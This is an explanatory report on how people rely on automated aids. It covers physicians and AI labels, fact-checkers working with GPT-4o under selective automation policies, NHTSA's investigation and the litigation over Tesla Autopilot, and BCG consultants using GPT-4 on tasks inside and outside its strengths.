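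The labels created a gap of about 20 points between the ratings for the two groups. One likely reason is that the labels affected which outcomes the physicians saw. In the second experiment, a typical physician saw about 16 recoveries after treatment in the "highly sensitive" group and 8 in the other, only because they had treated more patients in the first group. Anyone who counted recoveries without working out rates would have thought the AI was right. In line with this, physicians who treated more of the "less sensitive" patients gave the drug higher ratings for that group (correlations of 0.40 and 0.57 in the two experiments).

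Physicians' opinions of the AI did not explain how closely they followed it. After the first experiment, they rated its reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but those who rated it higher did not treat the two groups more differently. A single rating given at the end may be too crude to reveal a connection. The physicians also had no symptoms or test results to compare with the label, so even someone who doubted the AI had little else to go on at first. Vinas and colleagues did not tell the physicians how well the AI worked, and think the physicians probably assumed someone had already validated it. They suggest physicians would have paid more attention to the outcomes if the instructions had described the AI as experimental.

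## Fact-checkers who overrated their own judgement

An operator can underuse a good aid because they underrate it or overrate their own judgement. Either mistake can lead to the same decision, so it is impossible to tell from the decision alone which one the operator made. Nikhil Agarwal and Alex Moehring, who had worked on the radiology study, tried to separate the two in a fact-checking experiment with the economist Alexander Wolitzky. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, they also used the results to work out which statements people should check and which the AI should decide alone.

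### Checking statements from Wikipedia

In July 2024, 1,501 US adults recruited online each judged 30 statements from a database of about 42,000 based on Wikipedia. Annotators had labelled 65.4% of the statements true and the rest false. Participants used a slider to give the probability that a statement was true, and anything above 50% counted as "true". They could look things up, and each page linked to a Google search. After each statement they saw the correct answer.

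Participants earned 35 cents for a correct answer. They could also win $20 in a lottery, and more accurate probabilities improved their chances. Someone who was 70% sure that a statement was true therefore did best by saying 70%.

Before answering, participants saw an AI's estimate of the probability that the statement was true. The AI was GPT-4o, one of the leading models at the time, without internet access. The researchers asked it whether each statement was true or false and recorded the probabilities it gave to "true" and "false" as the next word. They calibrated these scores by sorting them into 200 groups and replacing each score with the share of statements in its group that were true. The instructions explained that the predictions were calibrated, and a short quiz checked that participants had understood.

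### Where people beat the AI

Let x be the probability the AI assigns to a statement being true. Someone who always follows the AI answers "true" when x is above 0.5 and "false" when it is below. They are right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. This is 90% when x is 0.9 or 0.1, but only 50% when x is 0.5.

Agarwal and colleagues compared this with V(x), the chance that a person who sees the prediction x answers correctly. They estimated V(x) by fitting a smooth curve to the participants' 45,030 answers.

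| AI's probability that the statement is true (x) | Accuracy of following the AI | Accuracy of people who see x, or V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when x was between 0.33 and 0.69, and worse outside this range. The gains and losses nearly cancelled out, so participants were right 73.5% of the time, while the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time.

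Participants could have avoided the losses by copying the AI's answer whenever its confidence was high. But Moehring told Krass (2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*) that they sometimes overruled the AI even when it gave a 95% chance that a statement was true.

### From V(x) to the best policy

The researchers used V(x) to design a policy for dividing the work. The first step, called selective automation, is to decide which statements the AI should handle alone. The AI should decide wherever max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x), which happens when x is below 0.33 or above 0.69. People should decide the rest.

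The second step is to decide what people should see. Suppose the AI's prediction is 24% for half of a set of statements and 81% for the other half. People who see these predictions are right 73% of the time on the first half and 79% on the second, or 76% on average. If they learn only that the average prediction is 52.5%, V(x) implies they will be right about 63% of the time. Exact predictions are better here because the curve of V(x) lies below the straight line between the two points. If the curve never rises above the line between any two of its points, it is convex, and showing people the exact prediction is always at least as good as showing them something vaguer.

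A statistical test found no evidence against V(x) being convex (p = 0.96). V(x) might not have been convex if confident predictions had made people much more careless. In Dell'Acqua's model of recruiters, for example, people stop checking once the AI's confidence is high enough, so their accuracy drops suddenly. Hiding some of the AI's confidence could then improve their decisions.

These calculations assume that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given. For example, people who see a prediction of 70% must do as well as people who are told only that the prediction is equally likely to be 50% or 90%, because in both cases the statement has a 70% chance of being true. This assumption allowed the researchers to use one curve to predict the results of untested policies.

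The best policy combined selective automation with showing people the AI's predictions for the statements left to them, and had a predicted accuracy of 75.1%. A simpler policy hid these predictions and told people only that 57% of the remaining statements were true. The best version of this policy had the AI decide slightly more of the statements, and its predicted accuracy was 74.8%. Hiding the predictions lowers accuracy only slightly because V(x) is fairly flat in the middle, so the AI's uncertain predictions add little to what people can find out themselves.

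If an organisation wants a person to make every decision, the best policy is to show every prediction. The researchers expected a three-level signal, like a traffic light, to work almost as well.

### Testing the policies

Before testing these predictions for *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky registered the policies they would compare. In September 2024, 2,000 new participants each judged eight statements under each of five policies, in random order.

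| Policy | Predicted accuracy | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's predictions | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see a three-level signal | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| Selective automation, and people see the AI's predictions | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Selective automation alone | 74.8% | 74.7% |

People who had to decide every case did better when they saw the AI's predictions, but still slightly worse than the AI alone. Selective automation with the predictions shown did 1.6 percentage points better than the AI alone, a statistically significant difference. Showing people the predictions improved the results of selective automation by only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

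Selective automation also more than halved the time people spent. When they decided every statement with the AI's predictions, people averaged 45 seconds per statement. Under selective automation, the average across all statements, including those the AI decided, was 20 seconds when people saw its predictions for the rest and 16 seconds when they didn't.

The policies ranked roughly as the researchers expected, but two results differed from their forecasts by more than chance would easily explain. People without AI did 1.6 points better than forecast, probably because statements the AI was sure about were also easier for people. This contradicts the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they are given. People who saw every AI prediction did 1.2 points worse than people in the first stage did under the same policy. This gap isn't evidence against the assumption,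 and may be due to differences in the participants or the longer session. As a result of the two differences, seeing the AI's predictions raised accuracy by about 3.5 points instead of the expected 6.2.

The predictions for selective automation were easier to get right because they could be wrong only about the statements left to people. Nobody judged the automated statements in the second stage, so the researchers filled in the AI's expected accuracy for them.

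Agarwal and colleagues also considered exaggerating the AI's confidence to make people follow it more. One scheme would show 100% whenever the AI's real prediction was at least 75%, and 0% whenever it was 32% or less. They calculated that accuracy would be 74.7% if people responded to the exaggerated numbers as they did to honest predictions. Once people learned what the exaggerated numbers meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% expected from honest predictions.

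### Showing evidence instead of a probability

People may benefit more from an AI's help on difficult statements if it gives them evidence. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker that could search the web was right about 87.7% of them. The researchers gave people the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident. The majority answer was right on 71.3% of these, compared with 60.5% for the AI. Using people's answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. This figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the confidence cut-off using the same sentences.

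Accuracy rose further, to 91.3%, when people also saw the search results and quotations that the AI had found. When they saw its verdict and confidence as well, they relied on it too much. A fact-checker learns almost nothing from a probability near 50%, but can use a relevant quotation to judge a claim even if the AI has misread the quotation. The advantage may not last, because Jain and colleagues found that even seeing only the evidence stopped helping as people got better at the task with practice.

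### Distrust or overconfidence

V(x) shows that people gave too little weight to the AI's confident predictions, but not why. They may have underestimated the AI's accuracy or overestimated the reliability of their own information.

The participants' answers showed signs of overconfidence. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true, and of those they rated as certainly true, 16% were false. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the database. When Agarwal and colleagues checked 50 statements themselves, they disagreed with three of the labels and could not settle another three. Errors at that rate could explain much of the 16%, but probably not most of the 29%.

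To measure overconfidence and distrust separately, the researchers first looked at answers people gave without AI, which reflect only their own information. They adjusted each answer to match how often statements with that rating were true. For example, if statements that people rated as 90% likely to be true were true only 75% of the time, the researchers treated a rating of 90% as a 75% chance of being true.

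Next, the researchers estimated how good people's own information was when they could also see the AI's predictions. This estimate allowed for changes in effort, such as spending less time or not searching the web. The researchers then compared statements with the same AI prediction, assuming that people with stronger evidence that a statement was true gave it a higher rating. This let them estimate how people combined their own information with the AI's and compare that with the best way to combine the two.

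People relied far too much on their own information and slightly too little on the AI's predictions. The researchers calculated that correcting only people's overconfidence in their own information would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting only their response to the AI would raise it by 0.1. Combining both kinds of information perfectly would raise it by 2.2 points.

The odds formula from the radiology section shows how this can change an answer. When Agarwal and colleagues fitted it to the fact-checkers' data, their own information had a weight of 1.6 and the AI's had a weight of 0.8. Both weights should be 1 if the two sources are independent.

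Suppose true and false statements are equally common. A person's search favours "false" by 3 to 1, and the AI favours "true" by 5 to 1. The correct odds are 5 to 3 in favour of "true", so the probability that the statement is true is about 63%. With the estimated weights, the person puts that probability at 38% and answers "false".

| Weight on own information | Weight on the AI | Probability of "true" |
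|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.8 | 38% |
| 1.6 | 1 | 46% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 1 | 1 | 63% |

Giving the AI its full weight still leaves the person's estimate of the probability that the claim is true below 50%, but correcting the weight they give their own information is enough to change their answer to "true".

This diagnosis depends on taking the slider ratings at face value. In the formula, whether someone answers "true" or "false" depends only on the ratio of the two weights, which is 2 to 1 in favour of their own information. A weight of 1 on their own information and 0.5 on the AI would produce the same answers, but would mean that people distrusted the AI and were not overconfident. The evidence for overconfidence is how extreme the ratings were. If people moved the slider further than their real beliefs justified, the researchers may have identified the wrong mistake, although the lottery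 gave people a reason to be honest.

The researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they did not ask participants to estimate their own accuracy or the AI's. Their model also assumes that everyone combines information in the same way. In the appendix, the participants labelled overconfident did better than the others, which is puzzling. The labels may be reversed, since the measure behind them gives higher scores to people whose ratings match the truth more closely.

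Beliefs about the AI seem to matter too. In another experiment where people received AI recommendations, the estimates suggest that people gave the AI more weight when they thought it was more accurate (*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026)).

### Why radiologists may be different

The radiologists seemed to make a different mistake, giving their own readings nearly full weight and the AI's far too little. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves but are more open to it. Krass quotes a similar explanation from Moehring, who thinks radiologists learn over time how reliable their own impressions are.

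The two tasks also differed in how much the AI's information overlapped with people's own. The radiologists and their AI looked at the same image, whereas the fact-checkers could search the web and GPT-4o could not. The fact-checkers' unaided ratings correlated only weakly with the AI's predictions, both among true statements (0.13) and among false ones (0.20). Treating the AI's predictions as independent of one's own judgement was therefore a reasonable approximation for the fact-checkers but a serious mistake for the radiologists.

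Professionals also differ in how well they know their own ability. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the readings of the same 227 radiologists, using 15 findings instead of the two main conditions, and compared each radiologist's average confidence with their accuracy. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with a gap between the two that was one standard deviation smaller gained about 0.5 percentage points more from the AI, which is about as much as the average gain. But the relationship was weaker, and could have been chance (p = 0.24), when Martin compared confidence with accuracy separately at different levels of confidence.

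### Less time on confident predictions

The fact-checkers also put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's prediction was most uncertain. Across all statements, showing the AI's predictions reduced the average time per statement from 48 to 45 seconds and the share of statements for which they used outside sources from 69% to 63%.

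This did little harm to the quality of people's own information. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the chance of that information leading people to the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points across all statements, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI rated below 25%.

The fact-checkers did less research on statements when the AI was confident. That would make sense if they planned to follow the AI, but they still overruled it too often. Requiring more research might improve their information slightly, but would not by itself stop them from overrating that information.

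### A much better AI

By 2026, AI models had become much better at this task. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the best policy would change with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026 that could search the web. They calibrated the model's predictions for 5,000 of the statements, then used V(x) from the 2024 experiment to estimate how well people would do with those predictions. They did not run a new experiment with people.

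| Estimated result | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| Accuracy if people decide everything and see the AI's predictions | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Accuracy of the best mix | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of statements left to people in the best mix | 45.5% | 13.9% |

The best mix beats GPT-4o alone by 2.3 points but GPT-5.6 Sol alone by only 0.4. People would still decide roughly one statement in seven, but most of these would be near the limits of 0.33 and 0.69, where people are only slightly better than the AI. Having people decide every statement would be more than three points worse than using GPT-5.6 Sol alone, because they would overrule too many of its correct answers.

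*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) also found little benefit from selective automation. It compared people with GPT-5-mini on tasks including factual questions, reading long documents and detecting deception. The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and sending some of its low-confidence cases to people raised this to 69.3%. The people were right and the AI wrong in 8.9% of cases, so sending exactly those cases to people could have raised accuracy much more. But they were hard to identify because the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

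The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol assumes that V(x) would be the same with a different AI, so that a person who sees a prediction of 50% from GPT-5.6 Sol is as likely to find the right answer as someone who saw 50% from GPT-4o. This may be too optimistic. GPT-4o could not search the web, so some of the statements it was unsure about were probably easy to look up. If GPT-5.6 Sol is still unsure after a search, a person using Google may struggle too. The benefit of involving people could then be even smaller than 0.4 points.

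People may also have changed since 2024. If they have learned to follow confident predictions, having them decide every statement would do less harm than estimated. If they have become less willing to do their own research, they would contribute less on the difficult statements.

The results may understate how good GPT-5.6 Sol is, because the researchers had to ask it to state a probability and it often seemed to give round numbers. When they used this method with GPT-4o, its accuracy fell from 73.3% to 67.5%. On the other hand, GPT-5.6 Sol might have found the database's answers online, although the researchers think its many errors make this less likely.

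Agarwal and colleagues checked 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, where it disagreed with the database, and found that the database was wrong or ambiguous in 12. If this small sample is typical, the model was clearly wrong on only about 5% of statements, rather than nearly 14%. Some of the estimated benefit from involving people could then come from their agreeing with incorrect labels.

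## Drivers supervising Tesla's Autopilot

The fact-checkers had no time limit, but a driver supervising a car that steers itself may have only a few seconds to notice that the car is about to hit something, perhaps after hours in which it made no mistakes. More than two million Teslas in the United States had Autopilot, which put their drivers in this position.

### What Autopilot did and what it asked of the driver

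Autopilot combined two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control held a set speed and slowed to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. Autosteer detected lane markings and nearby vehicles, and kept the car in its lane. Tesla classed the combination as Level 2 on a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that never needs a driver). A Level 2 car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver has to watch the road constantly and take over when necessary.

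Tesla checked drivers' attention mainly by sensing force on the steering wheel. If the car sensed too little, it displayed a warning, and if the driver kept ignoring the warnings, it turned Autopilot off. Force on the wheel is a poor guide to whether the driver is watching the road. According to InsideEVs, drivers of older Teslas could get past the check by jamming an orange into the wheel. Later cars also had a camera facing the driver.

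The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, reported in 2024 on 14 people who drove a Tesla for about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on. They set off nearly 4,000 warnings, and had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of those warnings. Over time they learned to respond before the warnings escalated. This shows that they had learned how the warnings worked, but not that they were paying more attention.

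### The crashes the regulator reviewed

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating Autopilot in August 2021. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2024) explains that Teslas using Autopilot had repeatedly hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency expanded the investigation in June 2022, under the number EA22002, and closed it in April 2024.

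NHTSA staff reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. They set aside 489, usually because they lacked data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the other 467. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Thirteen of these crashes were fatal, killing 14 people.

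For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA could estimate how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A car travelling at 70 mph covers over 150 metres in that time. NHTSA could tell how the driver reacted in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact, and in 78%, the driver either did not steer or steered less than a second before impact. Yet the drivers had been meeting Tesla's requirements for showing that they were engaged.

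The remaining crashes involved cars leaving the road. In 145, the car lost its grip on a wet or slippery surface, where Tesla advised against using the system. Some of these drivers may have trusted Autopilot as much in the rain as on a dry road, which is the lack of specificity that Lee and See warned about. In 111, the driver seems to have accidentally turned Autosteer off by moving the wheel, while the cruise control kept the car going. In 43 of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA studied in detail, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode Autosteer. A driver may know exactly how well Autosteer works but wrongly believe that it is on, an error engineers call mode confusion.

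NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the report that closed the investigation, concluded that Tesla had combined a capable system with weak checks on the driver. This created a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do, which NHTSA found had led to foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes. NHTSA also found that Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering and switched Autosteer off if they persisted, whereas competing systems let the driver steer and then resumed automatically. Tesla's design could therefore discourage even drivers who understood Autopilot's limits from taking part in the driving.

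The evidence that crashes were avoidable is stronger than the evidence that drivers had mistaken expectations. The crash data show how drivers reacted, but not what they believed about the car. To judge those beliefs, the agency relied on its specialists' assessments of the design, published research and the name "Autopilot". It wrote that the name suggests the driver is not in control and "may" lead people to trust the system too much.

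### A recall by software update

Tesla issued recall 23V838 in December 2023. The electric vehicle news site Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's findings about driver monitoring but agreed to add warnings. In its recall filing, Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists the changes, which Tesla delivered as a software update:

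- Drivers could choose to start Autopilot with a single pull of the lever. With this setting, accidentally overriding the steering also turned off the cruise control, so the car slowed down and the driver was more likely to notice.
- The car demanded more attention near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- It monitored the driver more closely just after Autopilot came on.
- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
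- On two models, the warnings were larger and higher on the screen.

None of these changes told drivers more about what Autopilot could not do. They addressed attention and mode confusion.

NHTSA soon doubted that the recall's changes were enough. It had found 20 crashes in cars with the update, and it opened an inquiry (RQ24009) into the recall on the day it closed the original investigation.

| Type of crash | Before the recall | With the update |
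|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 211 (45%) | 9 (45%) |
| Loss of grip | 145 (31%) | 6 (30%) |
| Accidental override of steering | 111 (24%) | 5 (25%) |

If the update had worked well against inattention and mode confusion, frontal and override crashes should have become a smaller share of the total. Their share didn't fall, but 20 crashes are too few to show whether the update worked. NHTSA had counted about 18 crashes of these types a month in the year to August 2023, compared with 20 in total in the first few months after the recall. That drop is also inconclusive, because the later count was preliminary and the agency did not yet know how far people had driven with the update. It asked Tesla for the mileage figures.

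The letter also raised more specific problems. When the cabin camera was covered, NHTSA's test centre found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Drivers of recalled cars had to find the single-pull setting in a menu, and they could switch it on or off while driving. Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

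By July 2025, Tesla had updated 98.6% of the recalled cars (2,002,587 of 2,031,220), according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2025). The inquiry into whether the update worked was still open that autumn.

### What people infer from a name

In 2019, the IIHS asked more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems, without telling them which company made each one or what it did. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using it. No more than 33% said so for any of the other names, such as "Super Cruise" or "ProPilot Assist". About 6% thought it would be safe to take a nap with "Autopilot", compared with about 3% for the others.

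The survey isolates the effect of the name well because people had almost nothing else to go on. But this also makes it a poor guide to what owners believe, since they have read the car's warnings and seen it make mistakes. In a later IIHS survey of about 600 regular users of three systems, published in 2022, 53% of Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% of Autopilot users and 12% of ProPilot Assist users. If the name were the main influence, Autopilot should have come first. Super Cruise, made by General Motors, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel and uses a camera to check that they are watching the road, so what a system lets drivers do may influence owners more than its name. The differences may also arise because people who want a self-driving car are drawn to certain systems.

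California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) took action against Tesla over the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". The second referred to a more capable paid package that also needs constant supervision. The DMV also objected to a claim on Tesla's website that the system was designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". Tesla replied that the DMV had known about the names since 2014 and 2016 and had implicitly approved them, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla's response to the DMV's false-advertising allegations* (2023).

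In December 2025, the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" were misleading and broke state law. The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the department first gave the company 60 days to deal with the word "Autopilot" (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and avoided the suspension (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). In January 2026, Tesla went further and discontinued Autopilot as a separate product in the US and Canada, which Electrek (2026) noted would also steer owners towards the paid Full Self-Driving package.

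Tesla still sued to overturn the ruling. It argued, among other things, that the DMV had never proved that consumers were confused, according to Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse 'Full Self-Driving' false advertising ruling*. The IIHS survey is some evidence that a name can mislead people who know nothing else about a system, but it doesn't show how many Tesla buyers were still mistaken once they had driven the car. The ruling did not depend on anyone having crashed because of a name.

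In a separate class action, drivers alleged that Tesla had deceived them about its cars' ability to drive themselves. In October 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that they could not sue as a group because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on Tesla's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider. Tesla is also dropping the "Full Self-Driving" brand in Europe to help win approval there, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026).

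### The Benavides verdict

A jury in Miami had to decide how far Tesla was responsible for one driver's inattention. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and her boyfriend, killing her and severely injuring him.

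In August 2025, the jury put a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered the company to pay $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault, because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. McGee testified that he had expected the car to help him if he made a mistake.

If that is what he believed, he may have crashed partly because he overestimated what Autopilot could detect, or did not realise that the car would not brake while he was pressing the accelerator. But people also reach for dropped phones in cars with no automation, and the verdict does not show that he would have kept his eyes on the road if Tesla had described Autopilot differently.

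The judge refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 business groups and the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed briefs supporting Tesla. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the three states asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (about $130 million). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed one of the briefs, lists the appeal as pending.

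A driver also pressed the accelerator before a fatal crash in Texas, where a Tesla hit a family's home and killed a 76-year-old woman. Federal investigators found that the driver had pushed the pedal all the way down and overridden Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. So a record that Autopilot was on before a crash doesn't by itself show that the driver was relying on it.

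### Tesla's safety statistics

Even if supervision sometimes fails, Autopilot could make driving safer overall by preventing more crashes than it causes. Tesla says it does, and for the third quarter of 2025 reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, compared with one for every 993,000 miles driven in Teslas without it.

The two figures come from different kinds of driving. People used Autopilot mostly on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile than on city streets. This could make Autopilot seem to improve safety even if it had no effect. For example, if Teslas have 0.3 crashes per million miles on highways and 1.5 elsewhere, with or without Autopilot, and 95% of Autopilot miles but 30% of other miles are on highways, the crash rates will be 0.36 per million miles with Autopilot and 1.14 without it. This roughly threefold difference would come entirely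 from where the cars were driven.

Gaps in Tesla's crash data also make comparisons with other makes unreliable. NHTSA found that Tesla mostly receives data about crashes in which an airbag or a similar device went off. An airbag goes off in only 18% of the crashes reported to US police. If one company counted only those crashes while others counted every crash reported to police, its cars would look more than five times safer even if they crashed just as often. Tesla also misses some severe crashes, because a car cannot send data if it has no mobile signal or the crash breaks its antenna.

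Tesla's executives have made similar claims about Full Self-Driving. In a letter, Senator Markey's office asks whether Tesla has data rigorous enough to support statements that a car using it is "10x safer" than one driven by a person and has "85% less crashes".

Crash counts can make driver assistance seem more dangerous than it is. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, reported that Teslas using driver assistance had 236 crashes in July 2026, the highest monthly total so far. Four of the crashes were fatal. Without knowing how many miles people drove with the systems on, we can't say whether the risk per mile had risen.

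A better method is to compare similar cars with and without the technology. In 2024, the IIHS and its sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute, did this for Nissan and BMW cars and found no convincing evidence that Level 2 automation prevented more crashes than simpler features such as automatic emergency braking. The IIHS's president compared the automation to heated seats, a convenience rather than a safety feature. The result may not apply to Tesla, whose system worked differently, but it gives no reason to assume that Tesla's crash figures reflect a benefit of Autopilot.

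### False belief or failing attention

NHTSA's figures do not show that most people using Autopilot had stopped watching the road, because the agency studied only crashes and so left out cases where an attentive driver braked in time. Suppose that drivers are inattentive 10% of the time, and that when Autopilot fails to see a hazard, an inattentive driver crashes in half of cases and an attentive one in 1%. About 85% of the crashes would then involve an inattentive driver. NHTSA's 82% is therefore compatible with drivers generally supervising Autopilot fairly well. There is also no comparable figure for ordinary driving, in which people also fail to brake for things they could have seen.

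It is also unclear why the drivers who crashed were not watching. Some may have believed that the car would stop for anything in its way. Others may have known that it could miss a parked fire engine and intended to keep watching, but stopped paying attention because nothing had happened for an hour. Laboratory studies had already found that people's attention lapses in this way when they monitor a system. The crash records look the same in both cases, with no braking until the last second.

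To find out whether drivers look away from the road because they hold false beliefs about Autopilot or because their attention fades, researchers would have to ask drivers what they expect of the car and then record where they look. If false beliefs are the main problem, drivers who know more about the system's limits should look away less, and a clearer name or better instructions would help. If fading attention is the main problem, drivers with accurate beliefs will look away almost as often, and only closer monitoring of drivers, or a car that gives them more to do, will make much difference.

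A driver could also look away deliberately while judging the risk correctly. Suppose the driver has to take over from Autopilot once every 5,000 miles. In the five seconds it takes to read a message at 70 mph, the car covers about a tenth of a mile, so the chance of having to take over in that time is only about 1 in 50,000. But a driver who spends a tenth of every journey looking away like this will be doing so during one in ten of Autopilot's failures, or about once every five years at 10,000 miles a year. Telling this driver how reliable Autopilot is would not change their behavior, because they already know. The threat of losing Autopilot for a week might, because they could then be penalized for looking away even when nothing goes wrong.

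## Chatbot users facing an AI that is strong at some tasks and weak at others

Autopilot only drives, but a chatbot will attempt almost any task that a person can describe in words. People use the same chatbot to correct grammar, plan a holiday and analyse a company's sales, and it may be excellent at one of these tasks and poor at another. Someone who knows exactly how well it corrects grammar may still have no idea how well it analyses sales. To use it well, they need a separate level of trust for each task, which Lee and See called specificity.

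People cannot reliably judge whether a chatbot can do a task by how hard the task is for them. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, point out that the language models behind chatbots were unexpectedly good at generating ideas, while some struggled with basic arithmetic, which seems easy for a machine. They call the boundary between the tasks where AI helps people and those where it harms their work a "jagged frontier", because two tasks that seem equally difficult can fall on opposite sides of it.

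The wording of a chatbot's answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. People who don't know a subject often hesitate or write vaguely about it, but a language model can write a false answer as fluently and in as much detail as a true one. Unless the designers display the AI's confidence, users have to judge the answer by its content, which is often hard because they asked about something they didn't know.

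### Consultants using GPT-4

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, who had run the recruiter experiment, and his colleagues worked with the Boston Consulting Group to test what happens on each side of the frontier. The participants were 758 consultants, about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The AI was the April 2023 version of GPT-4, then the most capable model available. Consultants had a reason to try hard, because the firm would report the top 20% to their supervisors, and the bottom 5% would lose a credit that counted towards their bonus.

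The researchers gave 385 of the consultants a project they expected GPT-4 to do well. The consultants had to invent a shoe for a neglected market and complete up to 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and writing a press release. Three people graded each answer.

The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth, using a spreadsheet of financial data and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer. The case was designed so that someone who simply gave GPT-4 the instructions and the files would get the wrong recommendation.

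In both projects, the researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after training through videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe project: quality (1 to 10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Shoe project: tasks completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Shoe project: minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
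| Brand case: correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Brand case: minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Brand case: coherence of the writing (1 to 10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

On the shoe project, consultants with GPT-4 worked faster, finished more and got higher grades than those without it. On the brand case, the two groups with GPT-4 were on average 19 percentage points less likely to be right. Most of them still reached the right answer, so they were not just copying GPT-4's first response. Adjusting for how familiar consultants already were with such tools barely changed the results.

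The training slightly improved grades on the shoe project but seems to have hurt performance on the brand case. The 11-point gap between consultants with and without training could be chance (p = 0.08), but those with training also spent less time on the case, and that difference is less likely to be chance. Learning good ways to use GPT-4 may have raised their opinion of it, or just made it quicker to use. The experiment measured correctness, time and writing, but not how accurate the consultants thought GPT-4 was, so it cannot distinguish these explanations.

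Fluent wording also made the mistakes harder for other people to spot. Graders who did not know which brand was correct scored the recommendations for coherence. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those with GPT-4 scored about 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than those without it.

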